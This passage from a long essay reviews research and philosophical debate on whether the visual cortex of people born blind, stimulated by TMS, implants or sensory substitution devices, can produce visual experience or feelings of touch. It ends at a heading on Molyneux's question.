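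Researchers usually stimulate the brain with transcranial magnetic stimulation, or TMS. They send a brief, strong current through a coil held against the scalp. The coil's magnetic field passes through the skull and produces a weak current in the cortex beneath, which makes neurons fire. A single pulse can cause a sensation or a muscle twitch, and a rapid train of pulses can disrupt whatever the area is doing. In the 1930s, the surgeon Wilder Penfield also produced sensations by stimulating the brain, using an electrode placed directly on its exposed surface. When he stimulated the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, patients felt something on a particular part of the body, and neighbouring points on the cortex corresponded to neighbouring body parts.

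### What the visual cortex does without sight

The occipital cortex, at the back of the head, mainly processes sight in sighted people. In people born blind, it responds to touch, sound, language, memory tasks and arithmetic. Neuroscientists call this cross-modal plasticity. Fine and Park (2018) estimate in *Blindness and Human Brain Plasticity* that early blindness changes how more than a quarter of the cortex works.

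A brain scan can show that an area is active during a task, but disrupting the area is a better test of whether the task depends on it. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*, a review, describes experiments in which magnetic pulses over the occipital cortex made early blind people worse at locating sounds, remembering words and identifying Braille letters, but did not affect sighted people's scores. The review also describes a blind woman, an expert Braille reader, who could no longer read Braille after a stroke damaged her occipital cortex on both sides.

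Early blind people also seem to depend on this area for language. In one experiment, nine early blind and nine sighted people heard a noun and had to answer quickly with a suitable verb, while researchers applied half a second of rapid pulses to one of several places on the head. Pulses over the occipital cortex caused errors only in the blind group.

These effects depend on when a person lost their sight. Pulses over the occipital cortex have little effect on Braille reading in people who went blind after about 14. Fine and Park set the boundary between early and late blindness at 16 because large-scale cross-modal changes become less likely after the early teens.

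The stimulation test is harder to interpret because the occipital cortex of people born blind is also involved in language and memory. Penfield could produce a feeling in the hand by stimulating an area that handles touch, but no obvious sensation goes with finding a verb. When surgeons stimulate the ordinary language areas of a sighted patient, the patient typically stumbles over words and feels nothing in particular. If a patch of occipital cortex in someone born blind now processes sentences, stimulating it might well produce no experience.

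### New functions or old connections

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the visual cortex of people born blind has taken on new functions. Bedny (2024), in *Neuroplasticity*, describes two views. On one, the area has switched completely from the early stages of vision to language. On the other, it still performs its original computations, but on information from a different sense. Bedny's own research supports the first view. A 2024 paper from Bedny's group calls the developing cortex "functionally pluripotent", comparing it to a stem cell. On this account, an area's function depends largely on which signals reach it early in life.

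Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that the cortex is never pluripotent (able to take on many different functions), even early in development. In their view, apparent takeovers are cases in which learning strengthens circuits that could already do the job. According to the University of Cambridge, they found no compelling evidence that the visual cortex of people born blind had ever developed an ability it did not have before. They attribute some blind people's extraordinary ability to find their way by sound to repetition and learning within the brain's existing architecture.

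Merabet and colleagues (2008), in *Rapid and reversible recruitment of early visual cortex for touch*, blindfolded sighted adults for five days and trained them intensively in touch. By the end, brain scans showed their occipital cortex responding more to touch, and they were better at telling Braille characters apart. New long-distance pathways could not have grown in five days, so existing links between touch and the visual cortex, normally masked by signals from the eyes, had probably become effective. Fine and Park are wary of the brain-scan result because statisticians have since found that the method used produces too many false positives. But they also report that magnetic pulses over the occipital cortex disrupted Braille reading in the blindfolded group and not in a comparison group without blindfolds.

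Existing connections do not easily explain why the primary visual cortex responds to sentences or sums. One proposal is that the usual order of processing is reversed in people born blind, so that higher visual areas send information back to the primary visual cortex, which processes it further into something more abstract. Fine and Park find this hard to believe because connections running backwards end in different layers of the cortex from those bringing signals in. They point out that most of the tasks involved make people hold something in mind for a few seconds. In sighted people, the same backward connections are active when they imagine or remember a sight, and blind people may use them in much the same way.

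Much of the visual wiring survives without any visual experience. Fine and Park report that connections among the early visual areas still follow the layout of the retina in people born without eyes, and that some areas respond to both sights and sounds in people who regain sight after early blindness. The circuits needed for a flash of light might therefore persist in someone who has read Braille all their life. If early experience had instead turned the visual cortex into language cortex, there would be little reason to expect a pulse of stimulation to produce light.

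Neither view settles what activity in the area feels like. The area could still work out which way things are moving, as it does in sighted people, but the result could feel like touch because the information came from the fingers.

### Dominance and deference

In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, Susan Hurley and Alva Noë ask what a person would experience if signals from the skin started to reach the area of the cortex that normally receives signals from the eyes. Their terms for the two possible answers have become standard in philosophy. If the experience is like seeing, the cortical area determines its character, which they call cortical dominance. If it is like touch, the new source of the signals determines its character, which they call cortical deference.

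Hurley and Noë think both occur. Their main example of dominance is the amputee who, when touched on the face, also feels a touch on the missing hand, because signals from the face have reached cortex that used to serve the hand. Another possible example is synaesthesia, in which some people see colours when they hear or read words. When these people listen to speech, brain scans show activity in a visual area associated with colour, which is not seen in other listeners. Hurley and Noë admit that it is unclear whether unusual wiring is responsible.

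One of their examples of deference is an experiment in which surgeons redirected nerves from the retinas of newborn ferrets to the auditory thalamus, a relay station for hearing, so that signals from the eye reached the auditory cortex. As the animals grew, some neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles, and the area developed a map of the retina like the one normally found in the visual cortex.

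Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur tested the behaviour of such ferrets in 2000, using animals that had been rewired in only one half of the brain. They trained the ferrets to respond in one way to lights and in another to sounds, placing the lights so that only the normal half received them. Then they showed a light that only the rewired half could detect. The ferrets responded as they had learned to respond to lights, although the signal had gone to the auditory cortex.

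Kupers and colleagues describe hamsters whose brains were rewired so that signals from the eye went to the auditory cortex. These hamsters learned to tell visual patterns apart as well as normal hamsters did. When researchers destroyed the auditory cortex, the rewired hamsters lost this ability, just as normal hamsters do when they lose the visual cortex. This is evidence that the rewired hamsters were using their auditory cortex to tell the patterns apart.

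If the ferret had heard the light as a sound, it should have given the response for sounds, so the result is evidence against the view that auditory cortex can produce only auditory experience. But the philosopher Ned Block doubted that it shows how the light felt to the ferret, as opposed to how the signal functioned in its brain and behaviour. The ferret couldn't describe its experience. The redirected signal may have carried information about the light's position and outline, and the ferret may have chosen the closer match of the two responses it knew, whatever its experience was like.

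Hurley and Noë count a case as dominance if activity in an area keeps the character that it normally or previously had. For an amputee, the normal and previous characters are the same, because the cortex for the hand used to produce feelings in the hand. For someone born blind they differ, because activity in the visual cortex normally produces visual experience in other people but has never done so in this person. Dominance would therefore require that the area's visual character is fixed before it has ever received a signal from sight. Evidence from people who lost a hand as adults does not support a claim that strong.

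Hurley and Noë think that Block's doubt doesn't apply to the human evidence. When researchers applied pulses to the visual cortex of early blind people who were reading Braille, the readers made mistakes, and some said that dots were missing, that there were extra dots or that the dots made no sense. Hurley and Noë infer that activity in these people's visual cortex now feels like touch. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the readers were touching real dots. If the visual cortex helps to work out the pattern, disrupting it would make the dots seem wrong even if the feeling of touch arose entirely in the somatosensory cortex. A better test is to stimulate the visual cortex of people whose fingers aren't touching anything and ask what they feel.

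### Tingling on the tongue and in the fingers

Ron Kupers, Maurice Ptito and their colleagues ran this test twice. The first study, *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia* (Kupers, Fumal and colleagues, 2006), used a tongue display unit, which turns an image from a camera or computer into a pattern of weak electrical pulses on the tongue. ("Qualia" is a philosophers' term for the felt qualities of experience, and "somatotopically organized" means arranged like a map of the body.) Blind people and blindfolded sighted people trained with the device for a week and learned to use it equally well. The researchers applied magnetic pulses at many points over the occipital cortex before and after the training.

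Before the training, the sighted people saw phosphenes and the blind people did not. After it, four of the 13 blind participants felt a brief tingling on the tongue when a pulse reached the occipital cortex. The tingling varied in strength, extent and position with the point stimulated. Participants who had used more of their occipital cortex during an earlier task with the device, as measured by a brain scan, felt tingling from more points. None of the sighted participants felt anything on the tongue, although they had done the same training.

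In the second study, the researchers reasoned that if a week with a tongue device could have this effect, decades of reading Braille should too. Ptito, Fumal and colleagues (2008), in *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers*, applied single pulses across the whole occipital cortex of early blind Braille readers and blindfolded sighted people. The sighted people saw only phosphenes. Some of the blind people felt touches in their fingers, with different fingers affected depending on the point stimulated. People who read Braille faster and for more hours a day tended to have more of these points. The team's 2011 review maps the sensations of two readers who were born blind and reports that the person with the most finger sensations was also the best at reading Braille.

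That review presents the two studies as the first direct demonstration that activity in a remapped visual cortex feels like touch and not like sight. It describes the tongue result as something that happened in "blind subjects", without saying that nine of the 13 had no such sensation. The result shows that pulses over the occipital cortex can produce touch sensations in some blind people, but it is not evidence that activity in the visual cortex of people born blind generally feels like touch.

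The absence of phosphenes is in some ways the more important finding, and other studies suggest that it depends on a person's past visual experience. In 2000, Alan Cowey and Vincent Walsh produced phosphenes in a man whom retinal damage had left totally blind. Jan Gothe and colleagues (2002) compared blind people with different amounts of remaining vision and different visual histories, and found that phosphenes were harder to produce in those with the most complete loss of sight, especially those who had never seen. Another study describes a person who went blind suddenly and then saw phosphenes when hearing sounds. The phosphenes always appeared straight ahead, wherever the sound came from, and magnetic pulses over the person's primary visual cortex produced similar ones. In people who once saw, the visual cortex can still produce sensations of light even when sounds activate it, as dominance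 predicts.

Fine and Park note that people blinded at birth by common causes, such as damage to the retina in premature babies, can generally perceive light. A phosphene in one of them would not show that stimulation can produce visual experience in someone who has never perceived light. That has to be tested in people who have never perceived light, and there are few of them in any of these studies.

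### Where the sensation comes from

A magnetic pulse can have effects away from where the researcher aims it. Webster (2018) found that some people see phosphenes when the coil is on the top of the head, which researchers often use as a neutral comparison site. People with smaller heads, whose eyes and visual cortex are closer to the coil, reported them twice as often. Webster concludes that the pulses activated the retina or the early visual cortex from a distance.

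A similar worry about the tongue and finger studies is that the pulses spread forward from the occipital cortex and activated the somatosensory cortex directly. This is unlikely, because the current should have spread just as far in the sighted participants, and none of them felt anything on the tongue or in the fingers. Accidental spread also makes it hard to explain why the sensations were linked to earlier training and brain scans.

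A second route is harder to rule out. Ptito and colleagues suggest that in early blind people a chain of connections links the somatosensory cortex to the visual cortex. Signals might travel along it in both directions. A pulse over the occipital cortex could then start a signal that reaches the tongue or finger area of the somatosensory cortex, and activity there would make the person feel touch. Only blind people would feel it, since only they have strong connections of this kind, and heavy Braille use would strengthen them. This explanation fits the results about as well as deference does. But if it is right, the studies do not show how activity in the visual cortex feels, or whether it feels like anything.

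Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by disrupting the somatosensory cortex just before stimulating the occipital cortex. If the tingling disappeared, that would suggest it depends on the somatosensory cortex. If it remained, that would favour deference. But even ordinary touch may need several areas working together, so losing the tingling would not show that the occipital cortex contributes nothing to it.

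Expectation could also have played a part. After a week of electrical tingling on the tongue, a participant who knows that researchers are looking for sensations may notice or imagine one there. The sighted group had the same training, but they had phosphenes to attend to, while the blind participants were waiting for something to happen. Expectation explains the Braille study less well, because the readers had no laboratory training and the feelings varied from finger to finger with the place of stimulation. Lifelong Braille readers do pay close attention to their fingers, though. Stimulating the same points repeatedly in random order, without telling participants which comes next, would show how much suggestion matters.

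The failure to produce phosphenes has other possible explanations. The primary visual cortex is smaller in people born blind, so it might need a stronger pulse. However, Fine and Park report lower levels of GABA, a substance that reduces neural activity, in the occipital cortex of early blind people, which might make the area easier to excite. Magnetic pulses also activate a patch of cortex with millions of neurons in a pattern unlike anything the eye produces. More precise stimulation might produce an experience of light in people born blind.

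Ortiz and colleagues (2011) report evidence on the other side in *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience*. Seven of 18 blind people who trained for three months with a touch device spontaneously reported flashes of light in time with the touches, and only those seven had occipital activity in response to touch. For any of them who had once seen, this would be ordinary dominance, in which the visual cortex still produces visual experience. It would be a serious problem for deference only if it happened in someone who had never perceived light.

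### Implants that stimulate the visual cortex

A visual implant in the brain would give a stronger test than magnetic pulses can. Electrodes on or in the visual cortex, usually controlled by a camera, make the wearer see a pattern of phosphenes that roughly matches the scene in front of them. In 1968, Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin reported that a 52-year-old blind woman saw spots of light in fairly constant positions when they stimulated her visual cortex with 80 electrodes on its surface. In a Spanish study published in 2021, a 57-year-old woman who had been blind for 16 years could recognise some letters and the edges of objects with 96 small electrodes inserted into her visual cortex.

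In 2022, a team led from the Illinois Institute of Technology gave a volunteer its first wireless implant, which had 400 electrodes spread over 25 small units. The team reported a third recipient in October 2026. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, plans a device called Blindsight, and Musk said in early December 2026 that the first implantation was near.

Musk has also claimed that the Blindsight implant will let people blind from birth see for the first time, as long as their visual cortex is intact. No published case appears to support this, because there seems to be no report of anyone born blind receiving a cortical visual implant. The recipients whose histories are well known lost their sight after years of seeing. Their results, like those of the magnetic studies of late blind people, show that the visual cortex can still produce sensations of light long after blindness begins,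 but not that it can do so in someone who has never had any visual experience.

In adults born blind, the visual cortex is intact only in some respects. The tissue is present and much of its wiring has developed, but it has lost volume and has taken part in other tasks for decades. If disrupting it can interfere with Braille, word memory and finding verbs, an implant there might also interfere with abilities the recipient relies on. An adult born blind would therefore face a greater risk than someone who went blind at 40, with less reason to expect to see any light.

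The theories differ most clearly about what a person born blind would experience when the device was first switched on, before they had learned anything about the signals. If dominance holds even for cortex that has never received visual input, they should see spots of light. If deference holds, they should experience a sensation from whichever sense has been supplying the area with input, perhaps a touch on the fingertips or a sound. They might also feel nothing, as most of the blind participants did when Kupers's team stimulated them. That could mean that the cortex was doing something that produces no sensation, or that the electrodes did not activate it effectively.

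Practice could change what a recipient feels. Hurley and Noë hold that the feel of a sense depends on how its signals change as a person moves. In the handout for their paper, they predict dominance for stimulation that a person receives passively, and deference where signals fit into a pattern of action. On this theory, a recipient who could point the camera and learn how the signals changed might come to see, even if the first pulses had produced only a tingle. A defender of dominance could instead say that the visual circuits had needed time to recover.

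It would help if researchers recorded what the recipient felt from the first pulse onwards, and stimulated some electrodes independently of the camera throughout. If the recipient saw light on the first day, that would be hard to reconcile with deference. If light appeared only after months with the camera, and only from electrodes that the camera controlled, that would favour Hurley and Noë's view.

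## Can touch or hearing come to feel like sight?

Sensory substitution devices send a camera's picture through a sense that already works, usually touch or hearing. Some people born blind have spent many hours using them without an implant, pointing the camera and learning how its signals change. If practice could give people a sense they were born without, these devices would be a good way to do so.

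### From a camera to the skin or the ear

The neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and Carter Collins began developing the best-known early device in 1964, and *Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) describes how it worked. The user sat in a dental chair and turned two wheels to aim a television camera. The system divided the picture into a 20 by 20 grid, and each square controlled one of 400 small vibrators in the back of the chair. Each vibrator buzzed against the user's skin when its square was bright. A white stripe in front of the camera became a stripe of vibration on the user's back, which moved as the camera turned.

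The tongue display unit that Kupers and colleagues used works on the same principle. The tongue is sensitive and wet, so it needs only a small fraction of the voltage a fingertip needs.

The vOICe turns pictures into sound. It sweeps across the picture from left to right and plays each column of pixels as a mixture of tones. Higher pixels get higher tones and brighter pixels get louder ones, so a bright line that rises to the right sounds like a tone sliding upwards. According to *'Visual' Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution*, the vOICe can carry up to 25,344 pixels, compared with the back display's 400 dots. The EyeMusic, a similar device, carries 1,500 pixels but also encodes colour.

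### What trained users can do

In the early tests of the back display, people did much better when they controlled the camera. After 60 trials with a fixed camera and no feedback, they still did little better than chance at telling whether a figure was a circle, a square or a triangle. When they could sweep the camera over the figures and were told about each mistake, they got every answer right in their third set of 18 trials, taking a second or less.

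Seven people born blind trained for more than 40 hours each and learned to recognise about 25 objects, including a telephone, a coffee cup and a stuffed animal. A new object could take up to 15 minutes to identify, but by its fifth appearance they often needed less than 10 seconds. They could also describe how objects stood on a table, even when one hid part of another. In a separate test, six blind people, five of them born blind, judged which way a tilted checkerboard sloped. They were right 83 percent of the time and took 8.4 seconds on average. Sighted people who looked at the same 400-dot pattern on a screen were right 97 percent of the time and took 2.8 seconds.

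Later devices are more portable and have finer detail. *Learning visual to auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility*, from 2025, credits the vOICe with helping blind people to recognise objects and find their way around. Even sighted people in blindfolds, with no training, can make out some detail through it, as Haigh, Brown and colleagues (2013) found in *How well do you see what you hear?*

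Everyday scenes are much harder. The review *Navigation Systems for the Blind and Visually Impaired* reports that the back display easily overloaded users in outdoor tests. Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, point out that nobody had shown that users can follow several objects at once, as sighted people can. They doubt that better technology will close the gap, partly because the skin conveys much less spatial detail than the eye.

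The test scores measure information, but some incidents suggest that users perceived things and did not merely work them out. One experienced blind user, a psychologist, had taught students for years that an object's image grows as the object comes closer. In the chair, he felt the pattern on his back grow as an object approached the camera, and had an "aha" experience of the rule he had been teaching. Other users ducked when a turn of the zoom lever made the pattern grow.

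### Objects in front of the user

White and colleagues found that people described feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. Guarniero, a philosophy student born blind who trained with the back display, gave the most famous description of this change in 1974. He wrote that soon after he learned to scan with the camera, "the sensations no longer felt as if they were on my back". He came to perceive objects as having a top and bottom and a left and right, but no depth, in "an ordered two dimensional space".

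Deroy and Auvray complain that philosophers have given too much weight to this one report, from someone who was hardly a naive participant. The report is also weaker evidence about sight than its fame suggests, because Guarniero describes the location and arrangement of objects, which is perceptual content, but in this passage mentions no light, brightness or colour.

We can also feel things at a distance through touch. Deroy and Auvray's *Beyond vision* begins with Descartes's example of a person crossing rough ground in the dark with a stick. Someone practised with a stick feels the stones at its tip rather than in the palm, yet nobody would say that the stones look like anything.

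Brain scans leave the question open, as they did for touch without a device. *Crossmodal Recruitment of the Ventral Visual Stream in Congenital Blindness* reports that, after training with a tongue display, people born blind used several occipital areas to recognise shapes, in a pattern much like that of sighted people looking at shapes. The researchers thought visual imagery an unlikely explanation, partly because these people had no visual experience. But that reason assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether people without visual experience can have visual imagery.

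### Light from sounds and touches

Reports of seeing light come from people who could once see. *Visual experiences in the blind induced by an auditory sensory substitution device* (Ward and Meijer, 2010) describes two blind people who developed detailed visual experiences within months of constantly using the vOICe, a device that turns images into sound. The experiences kept changing over the following years, and some sounds began to trigger them even without the device. Ward and Meijer think the experiences probably depended on what the two people had seen long before.

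PF, a late blind woman who used the vOICe, says of the device that "it is sight" and compares it to watching black-and-white television, according to 2013 slides by its inventor, Meijer. She could still perceive some light through a small slit in her left eye. Without the device, this light looked like grey fog. Her report therefore describes a change in visual experience she already had.

*A case study in phenomenology of visual experience with retinal prosthesis* (Maimon, Yizhar and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with GB, a man who could compare a retinal implant with the EyeMusic. He was born with poor sight and lost the last of it at 44. He later received the implant, which stimulates the retina electrically based on images from a camera, and then trained with the EyeMusic for about nine months. He correctly located people and objects in 16 of 20 attempts with the EyeMusic and 14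 of 28 with the implant. Guessing would have succeeded about three times in ten.

The implant gave GB flashes, but he would not call the result seeing. With the EyeMusic, however, he said that he could not tell anyone a shirt was green without seeing a green shirt. This may not mean that hearing had come to feel like sight, because just knowing something's colour was enough to call up an image for him. He said that if someone knocked on a door he knew to be brown, he would immediately see it as brown. He may have got the colour and shape from the EyeMusic and the rest from his memory of seeing. Training did affect the images, since the colours in the EyeMusic's code came to him faster than purple, which is not in it.

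Someone born blind has had no chance to learn this kind of association between a look and a sound or touch. The study by Ortiz and colleagues allows a comparison between blind people with different histories. Its 18 participants had lines pressed into one palm for an hour a day, five days a week, for three months. In the last three weeks, seven of them began to report flashes of light, which stretched into lines at the same angle as those on the palm. Four of the seven said the feeling of touch faded as the light grew stronger.

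None of the four participants born blind reported light. Six of the seven who lost their sight between the ages of one and 12 did, but only one of the seven who lost it at 16 or later. The difference between the first two groups is large, but four people are too few to show that it could never happen in someone born blind. Two of the four could perceive a little light, so a lifetime of faint light was evidently not enough for them.

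The result for the late blind is more surprising, because they had seen the most and should have had the richest visual memories. Ortiz and colleagues suggest that touch can recruit the visual cortex if that area has had some visual stimulation, but not too much. They noticed this pattern only after the fact, so a new study needs to test it. After training, the sighted control group had activity in their visual areas when the lines touched them, yet none of them saw any light, so that activity was not enough to make them see it.

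### Echoes that people feel on the face

Some blind people detect objects at a distance without any device, by clicking with the tongue and listening to the echoes. The echoes can reveal an object's shape, size, distance and movement, according to *Visual sensory stimulation interferes with people's ability to echolocate object size*. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Evidence Accumulation in Human Click-Based Echolocation* (García-Lázaro and Teng, 2026) compared four blind experts with 21 sighted beginners. The experts located echoes far better and became more precise when they heard more clicks.

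Thaler, Arnott and Goodale (2011), in *Neural Correlates of Natural Human Echolocation*, scanned two experts, one blind from early in life and one who lost his sight later, while they listened to their own clicks. In both, the primary visual cortex was more active when the sounds included echoes than when the researchers had removed them, but the auditory cortex was not. This suggests that the visual cortex helped extract spatial information from the echoes. The result does not show that the echoes looked like anything, particularly to the expert who had lost his sight early.

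People's descriptions of such abilities can be misleading. From the eighteenth century onwards, observers noticed that some blind people could sense a wall before reaching it. Many of these people said they felt pressure on the face, and the ability became known as "facial vision". In the 1940s, the psychologist Karl Dallenbach and his students showed that it depended on echoes. One participant gave up his belief in facial vision only after wearing a veil that kept moving air off his skin.

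Eric Schwitzgebel and Michael Gordon argued in 2000 that these people were wrong about their own conscious experience because they mistook hearing for touch. *Introspection, Anton's Syndrome, and Human Echolocation* argues instead that people can use echoes without consciously hearing them, and may really feel something on the face, perhaps because the muscles tense before a collision. They would then be right about what they felt, though wrong about how they detected the wall.

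Either explanation is a reason to be cautious about device users' reports. Someone who says that a sound "is sight" may be wrong about what the experience is like, or may be having a visual image that the sound triggered.

### Seeing as a way of moving

Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's sensorimotor theory, published in 2001, would explain why moving the camera mattered so much. In *Rewired animals and sensory substitution* (2013), O'Regan argues that feeling a sponge's softness consists in pressing it and having it give way, so no area of the brain has to produce a "soft" sensation. The theory also explains the differences between the senses by how what you sense changes when you move. When you see a cup, its image shifts if you turn your eyes, grows if you walk towards the cup and disappears if you blink. When you hear a bell, blinking does nothing, but turning your head can change which ear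 the sound reaches first.

On this theory, an experience is visual if the person has mastered the pattern of changes typical of sight. A camera that sends its picture to the skin or the ears reproduces part of that pattern. Someone who masters the device should therefore have a partly visual experience, even if they were born blind and the signals travel through the nerves for touch or hearing. O'Regan accepts that the experience would be only partly visual, because it is visual to the extent that the device allows the user to interact with things as sighted people do.

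The back display offers some support, since users perceived objects as out in the room only when they controlled the camera. O'Regan adds that users report "something like" a visual sensation within hours or even minutes, probably too soon for the brain to have rewired itself. But in his own comparison, a person writing with a pen feels the roughness of the paper at the tip, and that feeling is still touch. Active use can therefore move a feeling outwards without making it visual.

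The reports of light fit the theory less well, because they are more closely related to a person's history of sight than to how much control the device gave them. Ortiz and colleagues used no camera and did not let participants move their hands, so there was no visual pattern of movement to master, yet seven people reported seeing light. This is compatible with Hurley and Noë's view, since they expect activity in a cortical area to keep feeling the way it did before when stimulation is passive. It is harder to reconcile with O'Regan's claim that areas of the cortex do not generate experience at all.

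The checkerboard test also raises a problem for the theory. The blind and sighted groups could both move the camera and received the same 400 dots, but the sighted people saw points of light, and nothing suggests that the blind people did. A defender of the theory could reply that the two patterns were not the same, because the sighted people could also move their eyes over the screen, look away or blink. A fairer test would give people born blind a lightweight head-mounted camera and years of practice. If they still described only shapes and positions, the defender would have to say which missing part of the pattern explains why they did not see light.

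### Is it touch, reading or something else?

Ned Block (2003) and Prinz, in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception* (2006), argue that the experience still belongs to the sense that the device uses. For Block, the user perceives objects in space through sensations of touch. Prinz accepts that movement affects what people see, but denies that it is part of seeing itself. The back display can be understood this way. Sweeping the camera may help simply because the skin detects changing edges better than steady patterns, and practised users could tell vertical from horizontal bars without moving the camera.

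Noë has an answer to the last point. According to *Precis of Action in perception* (Noë, 2006), what a person perceives depends on what they know how to do as well as on what they are doing. Even when the camera is not moving, a practised user knows how the pattern would change if it moved. This protects the theory from the objection but makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can fix a camera in place more easily than they can remove a person's knowledge of movement.

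Deroy and Auvray think both sides are wrong to treat using a device as a kind of perception like sight or touch. They compare it to reading. Readers learn to get from marks on a page to words they already know by ear, and with practice they do so without effort. Similarly, vOICe users learn to get from sounds to shapes they already know by touch. This explains why users benefit from learning the rules, and why they identify new objects faster when the objects belong to a familiar category.

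The comparison with reading suits the vOICe better than the back display, because a square made of tones needs much more decoding than a square on the skin. It also suggests why only some users report light. Many readers hear an inner voice that draws on speech they have heard. If using a device is similar, late blind users could have images drawn from what they have seen, while people born blind would perceive shapes and positions without visual images.

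*Sensory Substitution is Substitution* proposes that the experience is neither visual nor tactile but spatial. That fits Guarniero's description well, but it fits less well with what blindfolded sighted people told Auvray's team about the vOICe. Many found it more like seeing when they located things and more like hearing when they identified them, and some compared it to sonar. *Training-induced plasticity enables visualizing sounds with a visual-to-auditory conversion device* (Pesnot Lerousseau, Arnold and Auvray, 2021) reports signs that visual processing becomes involved in identifying the sounds after training. The experiment used an interference test, which measures whether what people see disturbs their judgments of what they hear, so the finding cannot be extended to people who have never seen.

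### The same shape with a different feel

Philosophers have also used such cases against representationalism, the theory that what an experience represents determines what it is like to have it. On this theory, a device that let someone born blind represent everything that sight represents would also give them the experience of seeing.

1. If content fixes character, no two experiences can represent the same things and differ in what they are like.
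2. A practised user of a touch display and a sighted person can both perceive a square of the same size in the same place.
3. What this is like for the user differs from what it is like for the sighted person.

It seems to follow that content does not fix character.

The usual reply is that the second premise covers only part of each experience. The sighted person also sees the square's colour, the shadows on it and the wall behind it, and the user may also feel vibrations. These differences in content might fully explain why the two experiences feel different.

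The critic can try to remove the extra content by supposing that the sighted person sits in a dark room and sees only a square of lit dots. That person still sees brightness, but the device carries information about brightness too, because its vibrators respond to bright parts of the picture. Many representationalists hold that an experience represents whatever it reliably tracks. By that standard, a practised user's experience represents brightness, and an EyeMusic user's represents colour, even if the user has never seen. A representationalist who wants to avoid this result must explain why the user infers the brightness rather than perceiving it.

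Dominic Lopes defended a strong form of the third premise in his 2000 paper "What Is It Like to See with Your Ears?" He holds that experiences of touch and sight each have a distinctive character. If that is true even of experiences of shape, removing colour and shadows would not make them alike. A representationalist can answer that the experiences would still differ in content, because sight presents a shape from a point of view, so that a tilted plate looks narrower, while touch presents it through contact with the body.

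The third premise is also less certain for some users than for others. Sighted users can try a device with their eyes shut, then open them and notice the difference. But PF and GB describe the experience as sight, so they may deny the premise in their own case. For someone like Guarniero, we can only infer the difference from what he left out of his description, because he has never seen and no sighted person has had his experience of the device.

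A more modest form of representationalism avoids the argument by making the character of an experience depend on both its content and the sense through which the person perceives. The device user's experience can then have the same content as the sighted person's but a different character. However, this version no longer explains what makes an experience visual, and would need another theory to do so, such as the sensorimotor theory or an account of the visual cortex.

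## Is the shape that is felt the same as the shape that is seen?

The argument against representationalism assumes that a person can perceive the same square by touch and by sight. Shape is one of the common sensibles, along with size, distance and motion, and people born blind perceive all of these through touch and hearing. If spatial content is the same in every sense, people born blind lack colour, brightness and perhaps a certain feel, but no spatial content. If touch and sight have different spatial contents, which sighted people learn to match, people born blind lack one kind of spatial perception.

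Marius von Senden reviewed the published reports of cataract operations in 1932 and concluded that people born blind have no real awareness of space, only sequences of touches and movements. Gabias's description of picturing a table all at once is some evidence against this, and so are blind people's drawings.

### Outlines and perspective without sight

The psychologist John Kennedy studied raised-line drawings made by blind people. Many of them had hardly ever handled a picture, yet they could identify some drawings by touch. They drew lines for edges and for the places where a rounded surface turns away, and they often left out parts that would be hidden from a given position.

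In 2006, Kennedy and Igor Juricevic described a practised draughtsman called Esref, who had been totally blind since birth. They placed cubes at several positions around him and asked him to draw them. He shortened the sides that extended away from him and made their edges converge, which is roughly how perspective drawing works. Kennedy argues that he could do this because perspective depends on direction, which people can also sense by touch. When someone points to the four corners of a long table, their arm swings through a smaller angle between the two far corners than between the two near ones.

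Esref had drawn for years among sighted people, so he may have picked up some of their conventions. The experiment with the tilted panel showed that blind people without his practice don't always draw this way. His drawings are good evidence that people born blind can grasp how things are arranged from a point of view, but not that they ordinarily perceive things in perspective.

### Brain areas that respond to shape from either sense

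In 2004, Pietro Pietrini and colleagues scanned the brains of people recognising faces, bottles and shoes. In sighted people, an area on the underside of the temporal lobe that helps them recognise things by sight responded with a different pattern to each category. For bottles and shoes, the pattern was similar whether people saw the objects or felt them. People born blind also have distinct patterns there, so the patterns cannot depend on memories of seeing. Neuroscientists call an area like this supramodal because it does the same job whichever sense supplies the information.

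Emiliano Ricciardi and colleagues found something similar for motion in 2007. They moved patterns of raised dots across people's fingertips while scanning a brain region that responds to visual movement. In sighted people, only the front part of the region responded to movement on the skin. In people born blind, the response extended into the back part.

These results favour shared content, but only at a coarse level. A pattern that distinguishes shoes from bottles could reflect their shape or what people do with them. The similarity between sight and touch did not extend to faces, and the motion region was organised differently in people who had never seen.

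### What touch does differently without sight

Touch develops differently in people who have never seen. Green (2024), in *Newly Sighted Perceivers and the Relation Between Sight and Touch*, discusses an experiment in which people born blind were worse than sighted people at judging by touch which way something was tilted, but better at judging size. In another, blindfolded sighted people recognised squares, rectangles and triangles by touch faster when the shapes were in their usual orientation, such as a triangle resting on its base. People born blind were equally fast at every orientation. The advantage for the usual orientation therefore seems to come from sight.

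*The role of visual experience in haptic spatial perception* (2025) reports a test in which people felt a model made of two LEGO pieces for eight seconds, then searched for the same two pieces in a bowl of twelve. Early blind people made more errors than late blind or sighted people, and errors rose steeply with the share of life spent blind. *Early visual experience influences haptic cross-sectioning ability* (2026) found that early blind people were worse at matching a solid they had felt to the flat figure that a cut through it would produce. Because other studies it cites found that early blind people recognised shapes by touch as well as sighted people did, or better, the paper attributes the poor scores to difficulty in working out the cross-section, not to any weakness in representing the solid.

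Another difference is in how people link shapes with sounds. Most sighted people think "bouba" is a better name for a rounded figure and "kiki" for a spiky one. *Visual experience shapes the Bouba-Kiki effect and the size-weight illusion* (2023) found no such preference in blind people who felt the shapes, or in people whose congenital cataracts had been removed in the previous few months. One explanation the researchers consider is that a hand has to follow a contour bit by bit, whereas an eye can take in the whole figure at once.

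None of this supports von Senden, since people born blind do perceive shapes, sometimes more precisely than sighted people. But the differences are compatible with the view that a felt square and a seen square are alike only because squares cause both, a view philosophers debated long before brain imaging existed.

### Molyneux's question

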